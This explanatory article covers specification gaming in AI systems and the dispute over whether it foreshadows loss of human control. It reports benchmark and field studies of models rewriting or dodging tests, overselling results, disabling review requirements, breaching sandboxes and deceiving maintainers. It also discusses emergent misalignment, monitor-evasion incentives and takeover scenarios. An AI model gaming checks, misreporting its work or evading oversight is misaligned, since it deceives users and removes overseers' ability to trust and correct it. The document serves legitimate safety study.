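# Specification gaming and the dispute over speculative future AI in risk debates

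## What is the disagreement about?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal measure of success without doing what a system's designers intended. For instance, an AI system rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Some researchers treat such behaviour as early evidence that much more capable systems could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Critics reply that this argument depends on machines nobody has built, and that debates about risk should consider only what present systems do.

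The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic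 had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Others rejected the alarm for very different reasons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" of fears and said the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could mitigate the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The posts collected in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) focus on competition with China and the motives of people who want limits, and contain little about how AI systems behave. Two critics addressed the evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon's warning was vague and came without proof. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill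 Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own.

### Terms that the two sides use differently

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. For example, being able to break into a company's network is a capability, while how often a model does so unasked during another task is a matter of propensity. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Few people doubt that the models showed the capability to do this. It is harder to tell what the break-ins show about propensity, because the developers had equipped the agents for hacking and, on Newport's account, had also removed the usual guardrails and left them running for long periods without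 supervision. The distinction matters throughout the dispute because most measurements of AI progress cover capability, while predicting that a system will escape control also requires a claim about propensity.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Public discussion often doesn't distinguish it from a broader set of bad outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control to others. Shortening a quotation can also blur the distinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan's report ended the quotation just before the words in brackets, which Newport included.

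Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an "AI takeover" within three years at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant a world in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during or after such a transition, and as calling it the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. His estimate is not directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because it covers a wider class of outcomes over a shorter period and assumes that nobody slows development.

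Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which requires the system to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. *The Problem* states the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. Many of the alarmed think superintelligence could arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. According to TechSpot, Hubinger called the risk from current models low and said his worry was superintelligence arising in this way. Zeteo reported that Coxon similarly told CNN he is frightened by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models can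 do now.

### The argument from specification gaming

The argument that connects an AI rewriting a test to the end of human control needs five premises. It begins with the proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as using passed tests to stand in for working code.

| Premise | Observation or projection | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers train and test AI systems on proxies. | Observation | What is specification gaming, and why do AI systems do it? |
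| 2. Systems exploit gaps between the proxy and the intention. | Observation | What is specification gaming, and why do AI systems do it? |
| 3. More capable systems find larger and better hidden exploits. | Observation for the models compared so far, projection for later ones | Does specification gaming get worse as AI systems become more capable? |
| 4. Far more capable systems are coming soon. | Projection from measured progress | When is it sound to extrapolate a trend? How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been? |
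| 5. At that level, exploitation could defeat human control and cause catastrophe. | Projection | Would ordinary testing and gradual deployment catch the problem in time? Can the probability of extinction from AI be estimated? |

Premises 1 and 2 describe ordinary practice and recorded behaviour. Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton based their Toronto warning on them. According to Field's summary of the lectures in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), they said that training gives a model an incentive to score well, which differs from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. MIRI's review of the evidence, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found that models sometimes disregard explicit instructions while referring to them in their written reasoning.

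Premise 3 has some observation under it. Older systems mostly stumbled on their exploits by trying things at random, and the exploits were usually simple or slow to learn. Recent language models often reason about how their work will be graded and then take deliberate steps, sometimes many of them, to get the grade, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. There is also a theoretical reason to expect exploits to become better hidden. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a system that receives reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest version, suppose that breaking the rule adds *g* to the reward, that the monitor notices with probability *p*, and that the penalty is *c*. Breaking the rule then pays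 on average whenever

*g* > *p* × *c*.

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, a breach raises the system's expected reward if the monitor misses more than four in five breaches. Further training can lower *p* and make the system less safe, because a system that learns to avoid the monitor keeps more of its reward. Baum adds that separate training in good behaviour may not help much if the system can tell it from ordinary work, because the system can then learn to follow the rules only where doing so earns reward. This argument concerns incentives, and only experiments can show how often real training runs satisfy the inequality and how far the resulting models act on it.

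Premise 4 claims both that far more capable systems are possible and that they are near. People often conflate these claims, but someone who denies only the second postpones the argument without refuting it. The people who raised the alarm in 2026 hold both. Coxon wrote that "progress is not slowing". In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current trajectory, and the risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

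Premise 5 has the least observational evidence, and the argument depends on it most. Ajeya Cotra illustrated this step in an earlier essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, using a hypothetical model named Alex. Many copies of Alex work in the world and change it quickly. People keep rewarding Alex based on whether things appear to be going well, but they understand less and less of what it does. While they have firm control, Alex gets the most reward by pleasing them. Once their control weakens, it can get more by taking control of the rewards. On this account, gaming a test and seizing control are the same behaviour at two levels of capability.

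Nobody has observed the upper level. The nearest case that Christiano offered in Toronto came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the human maintainers stood in its way, it invented a second user to vouch for the code and hid the evidence. The episode is a real instance of a system working around human oversight to finish a task. Defeating the institute itself, let alone a government, would be much harder, and premise 5 rests on the assumption that greater capability would make it possible. The premise is only that this "could" happen, so a person may accept it while thinking the outcome unlikely.

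A familiar objection, that AI may not want anything, does not address this argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that in early 2025 he was calm mainly because an AI would need wants in order to want to kill anyone, and it was not clear that AI had any. He now counts his objections from that period among the "layer-1 arguments", which come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders, though he remains very uncertain how worried to be. The five premises above require only a system that reliably picks the actions that score best, whether or not it wants anything, and a world in which some of those actions are disastrous.

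### Three ways of reasoning about systems that do not exist

Some people hold that claims about risk should rest on present systems alone. This rule is useful because researchers who disagree about an existing model can run it again, and a regulator can act on a product that has a name and an owner. Forlini's complaint that Coxon pointed to no project anyone could shut down, and no specific occasion on which a company had ignored a warning sign, reflects this outlook. Someone who follows the rule can accept premises 1 and 2, but only as much of premise 3 as the existing comparisons support. However, people who follow it get no warning of a danger that first appears in a system more capable than any yet tested. Anyone comfortable with the rule has to believe that such dangers appear early, while they are still small.

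Reasoning from trends means extrapolating from present systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did this after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He wrote that, given how fast capability was growing, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The inference requires that capability keep growing and that the propensity to misbehave stay as bad or get worse as it does. Hubinger's position shows that capability can grow without that propensity following the same trend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, and said that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose the model. He is still very worried about later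 systems because he expects capability to reach a level where good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how those systems will behave, not because he sees behaviour getting worse.

A further group argues from the nature of goal-directed systems rather than from trends. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong goals, with lethal results. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* outlines a similar argument before listing gaps in it. Among its reasons for expecting goal-directedness are that such systems are economically valuable, that training may produce them unintentionally, and that a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. On this view specification gaming only illustrates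 the risk, and the case would stand even if nobody had ever seen a model cheat on a test. This is also a weakness, because few observations could count against the case. Its defenders do use trends as well. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

Suppose that next year's models stopped gaming their tests altogether. This would reassure people who reason only from present systems, and largely reassure those who had been watching the trend in gaming. MIRI's researchers would have little reason to relax, since a model clever enough to know what its testers want would also pass. A long stall in capability would reassure those who rely on trends, but it would only delay the risk predicted by the argument from goal-directedness, without refuting the argument.

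Refuting the argument from specification gaming would not rule out extinction risk. The physicist Michael Nielsen holds that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes out of control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

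People who reject the extinction argument rarely think AI is safe. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, and critics replied with a list of present harms that included exploited labour and stolen data (Popular Science, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*). Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, calls the industry's doomsday scenarios imaginary but military AI a real danger between nuclear powers. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person, yet finds it worrying that OpenAI's agents impersonated a website's administrator. Newport sounds more alarmed than Hubinger about today's systems. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low, while Newport considers unsupervised agents with hacking tools already hazardous and wants the companies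 to stop building them, though the damage he has in mind is well short of extinction.

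## What is specification gaming, and why do AI systems do it?

### How a proxy leads to an exploit

Training requires a numerical score, so developers replace a goal they can describe but cannot compute, such as a working program, with a proxy, such as the share of tests the program passes. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The goal affects training only through the proxy. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the system optimises the reward the designer implemented, not what the designer intended.

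Imperfect proxies are often unavoidable. In the game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface, but a learner succeeds so rarely that rewarding success alone teaches it nothing. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's score as the reward, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are too hard to specify exactly.

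The textbook cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, on which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Write *P* for the proxy score and *V* for the value to the designer. The trouble begins when an exploit *e* and an honest attempt *h* satisfy

*P*(*e*) > *P*(*h*) while *V*(*e*) < *V*(*h*).

Suppose an honest program passes 7 of 10 tests, while a useless program that ends the test run before any check can fail gets credit for all 10. Suppose also that each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of hitting on the exploit. The chance that *n* attempts find it at least once is

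1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This comes to about 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99% for 5,000. An exploit that a developer never sees in a few dozen trial runs can therefore be almost certain to appear during training.

Reinforcement then makes the exploit more common. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in a small group. In a group of eight, seven honest programs might score 0.7 and one exploit 1.0. The average is about 0.74, so the exploit is 0.26 above it and each honest program is 0.04 below. The update makes the exploit more likely and the honest programs slightly less likely. If each round of updates doubled the odds of the exploit, it would grow from one attempt in a thousand to about half of all attempts in ten rounds.

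Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, observed this kind of takeover with the same algorithm. By the end of training, models that had learned to game coding tests did so in nearly 100% of attempts. At that point every attempt in a group scores about the same, so the algorithm corrects almost nothing and the habit stays. Models learned to game the tests faster when the researchers had first trained them on documents about such exploits, with nearly every run doing so within 10 to 15 training steps.

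### Bugs, lack of skill and wrongly learned goals

In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour itself raises the score. Many bad results have other causes. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that first appeared in 2018, reserves the term for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. A model that lacks skill writes programs that fail the tests, so it does badly on both the proxy and the goal. An ordinary bug in its code usually lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so training does not favour it.

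A bug in the environment can still create an opportunity for specification gaming. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a flaw in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world, a danger that fixing the simulator would not remove. They compare it to a traffic management system whose designers might never have considered that the routing software has security holes.

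A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that used a wrong order, and the agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. This differs from specification gaming because the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of skill.

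Closing the loophole in the proxy can stop a particular case of specification gaming, while goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, longer training episodes that included the missing situations solved the problem. Some cases are hard to classify. One model learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. MIRI counts this as reward hacking, but if the labels were correct, it looks more like goal misgeneralisation.

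### Early cases

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In the best known, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race. But hitting targets along the course also earned points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet Dharna and colleagues record that it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

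Replacing a formula with human judgment does not always prevent specification gaming. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short video clips and choose the one that looked closer to success. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human approval was a proxy as well, and it failed because the evaluators could not judge depth from a single viewpoint. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

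Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wants. Someone testing a learning algorithm may be pleased that it found an unexpected way to get a high score. The same ingenuity produced AlphaGo's famous move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, though in that case a high score was also the intended result.

Recent chatbots provide a milder example. OpenAI trained a model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality using a second model that scored its answers, and the scorer happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The trained models began to mention them more, and OpenAI then trained further models on some of those outputs, which spread the habit. MIRI's account of the episode shows that a proxy can shape behaviour without anything that resembles cheating.

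### Does it help to tell a model not to cheat?

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR had found leading models exploiting flaws in how it scored its tasks, and it tested whether different instructions would stop them. MIRI reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Share of attempts that gamed the task |
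|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| An explanation that the result would help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The small differences between wordings deserve little weight. With 20 attempts per wording, for example, the gap between 80% and 70% would be two attempts. But no wording came close to eliminating the behaviour, and misunderstanding doesn't explain well why a model keeps gaming a task after being asked to use only the intended methods.

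A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated one of METR's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model. The task was to optimise a training process, and o3 gamed it in all 10 runs. Stating explicitly that the model must train and could not copy a reference model did not help. Adding a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced gaming to 3 runs in 10. The warning may have worked because it changed which strategies would score well, whereas the other instructions only described what the designer wanted. Ten runs of one model can't establish this, and the project's author considers the remedy brittle.

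### Tests beyond coding

Gaming is easy to detect in coding tasks, but these tasks might be unusual. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

Two of the settings include a comparison that helps separate gaming from ordinary poor judgement. In one, the model sorts a user's email and finds a message from a colleague recommending a better email assistant. The researchers measured how often the model told the user to ignore this message, then subtracted how often it gave the same advice when the colleague recommended replacing the user's Slack assistant. In the other, a customer-service model must give every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly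 one.

Other settings give the system a more direct incentive to cheat. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a data-entry agent finds that the file describing one of its tasks is empty, and the program that checks its work tests only the answer's format. In one such run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

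Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers also compared versions of four openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version gamed more in all four cases, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in this kind of training.

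These comparisons are the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to the behaviour in deployed models, though they don't fully separate a model's propensity to game a task from its ability to do so. Some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase reflects capability. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training records, so they could not tell whether the leading models were repeating exploits that had earned reward in training or had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

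Instructions worked better in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues than in METR's. When the researchers told the models not to use the specific exploit available to them, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. The researchers expect a smaller effect in real use, because developers can forbid only the exploits they have already thought of.

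### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to game coding tests, itself a limited form of misbehaviour, can change how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave models information about possible exploits, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. According to MIRI, the models that learned to game these tasks became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring systems and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

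Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Jose and Stastny think that models learn to associate cheating with bad character in general from their initial training text. If so, a model rewarded for cheating also becomes more like the sort of character that cheats.

The explanation suggests an odd remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the exploit acceptable, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still games the task, but it is following instructions when it does. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented the wider misalignment more reliably than the other remedies they tested.

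Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. In one of their misalignment tests, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking securities rules. Models that learned to game the coding problems became more misaligned overall, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to game. Training models beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described gaming as acceptable made misalignment worse. These models spoke favourably of gaming, but once they learned to do it they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

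Other groups have had less consistent results. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, gaming was consistent in their experiment, but wider misalignment varied between models and runs. The researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Earlier work at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), examined versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that gamed coding tasks. These models showed some misaligned behaviours but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

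Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with it behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when given instructions resembling the inoculation prompt, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models had trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. These models learned from fixed examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in a company's real training is uncertain. Overall, the evidence shows that gaming can lead to deception and sabotage, but not that it generally does.

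### Do contrived tests exaggerate the problem?

The first premise of the argument from specification gaming, that developers train and test systems on proxies, describes standard practice and needs little further support. The second premise is that systems exploit the gaps between those proxies and what developers want, and the experiments establish this for many models and kinds of task. They don't establish how often it happens in ordinary use, because many of the tests make gaming unusually likely. Some tasks have no honest solution. Jose and Stastny told their models about the exploits in advance, and in one multiple-choice setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the model which wrong answer would earn the most points.

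This objection is partly right. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they could not complete, the rate of gaming there fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. This suggests that models invented many of the answers because they had no clear alternative. The same approach worked less well on the coding problems, where models could abandon the task but often still submitted a program that passed the incorrect test.

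The choice of test can also change the result greatly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns against pooling gaming rates from different set-ups. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%, about 23 times as many. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, the increase from DeepSeek-V3 to its close relative R1 was 56%. Gaming increased in both comparisons, but neither gives a general rate for these models.

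Many cases arose without anyone trying to provoke them. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, mostly leaving out staged tests of misconduct. In one, a programmer rewarded an agent for seeing new screens in the game *Pokémon Red*, hoping it would explore. It stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly different images. A collection of striking cases like this can't be used to estimate how often gaming occurs.

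The best evidence on how often specification gaming happens is Transluce's August 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and its own staff's work. An AI judge looked for two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a falsely favourable picture of the work, such as by claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without permission. A second model challenged every verdict that a case was severe.

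| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own sessions, all cases | Transluce's own sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and the judge had instructions to exclude honest mistakes. In one example, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its changes into the main version of a project. It removed the requirement, merged the changes and then put the requirement back.

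These rates are far below the 80% in METR's tests, which supports the view that tests designed to expose gaming poorly estimate how often it happens in everyday use. The categories are also broader than specification gaming. Skipping a routine check out of habit counts as monitor evasion even if the agent gains nothing by it, and some users may have tacitly accepted the shortcuts. Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. On the other hand, many sessions had no review process to evade, which lowers the average, and the judge often could not detect failures that an agent left out of its report.

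The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they did it. Before disabling a check, they often described the step as "pragmatic" or "expedient", particularly when the code change seemed small. One agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a full review, decided the fix was too minor to need it, and went ahead without it.

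## Does specification gaming get worse as AI systems become more capable?

Premise 3 of the argument from specification gaming holds that more capable systems find larger and better hidden exploits. Gaming could get worse in three ways: systems could do it more often, do it with more skill, or cause more harm when they do it. These need not move together. As a rough guide, the total harm to expect is

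*N* × *f* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, *f* is the share of tasks that the systems game, and *h* is the average harm per gamed task. If *f* fell to a tenth of its present value while *N* and *h* each grew fivefold, total harm would still rise two and a half times. Skill matters mainly through *h*, because an exploit that reaches further or stays hidden longer can do more damage.

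### How often models game their tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two established collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told each model to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so it could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects in which one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 54%. Models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more on the altered ones. Among the Claude models, however, the newer and more capable ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

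A model needs skill as well as willingness to pass an impossible task, however, because the cheat has to work. The pass rate could therefore rise with capability even if models were no more willing to cheat. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On short programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. Under the same strict instructions, o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%, so a ranking of models may hold only for the instructions used to produce it.

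Most real tasks do have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as finding particular records in a large log, that had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero described in the previous section comes from this benchmark. Each job had a standard version and a hard version, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, typically 23 actions instead of 12.

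| Model | Success rate | Gaming, standard version | Gaming, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Models that succeeded more often gamed only slightly more, which suggests that capability alone does not drive gaming. The correlation across all 13 models is about 0.26, too weak in such a small sample to distinguish from no relationship. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, yet Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, while o3 did so in more than a tenth of its attempts. Gaming was more closely related to how the models were trained. For all four developers, Thaman found more gaming in the models that relied more on reinforcement learning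 for reasoning, although those models also differ in other ways.

All 13 models gamed the hard versions more. Any one of the small increases, such as Opus 4.5's, could be chance, but an increase in all 13 probably isn't. People give more capable systems harder and longer tasks, so a model may game any given task less than its predecessor did and still game more often overall. When Thaman linked steps into longer jobs, gaming rose sharply at five steps, when a model first had to produce something it could not check for itself.

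*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less gaming in stronger models. AI agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. The researchers measured gaming by subtracting the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

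This measure mixes gaming with lack of skill. In one run, an agent clearly gamed the tests by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible ones. Another agent might write each feature in good faith but fail to make the features work together. Stronger models make fewer mistakes like that, so their gap would shrink even if they gamed the tests just as often. Longer programs again did worse. The cutoff for the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

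In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published an audit of tests built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then repeated the tests without access to the public web or the later history of each project. The drop in each model's score roughly measures how much it had relied on looking up answers. The table shows results at high effort settings on one of the two test collections.

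| Model | Score with open access | Score with restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score rose by almost 15 points with open access but only 6 with restricted access. More than half of the apparent progress therefore depended on access that could reveal the answer. The two GPT models show no similar growth. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, was weaker than Opus 4.8 under restrictions, yet on the other collection it lost 20.7 points, compared with 14.1 for Opus 4.8. Some people would hesitate to call this gaming, since a programmer who finds a published fix has usually done the job well. The behaviour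 defeats the purpose of the test, but that doesn't show the model would ignore what an ordinary user wanted.

The studies also disagree about which models are exceptions to the upward trend. In *ImpossibleBench* the exceptions were the newer Claude models, but in Cursor's audit those models showed the trend most clearly and the GPT models were the exceptions. This makes it hard to credit any developer with having solved the problem, or to argue that capability alone produces it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents still gamed 57.1% of runs. Prompting them to consider whether their methods were valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

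### Fewer sandbox breaches, more suspicion of tests

Anthropic's recent models are the clearest case of misbehaviour falling as capability rises. Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a model while it works. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%.

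METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, so weakness alone does not explain why the newer model did not get out. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier pair of models showed a smaller improvement. In *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction not to game them, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

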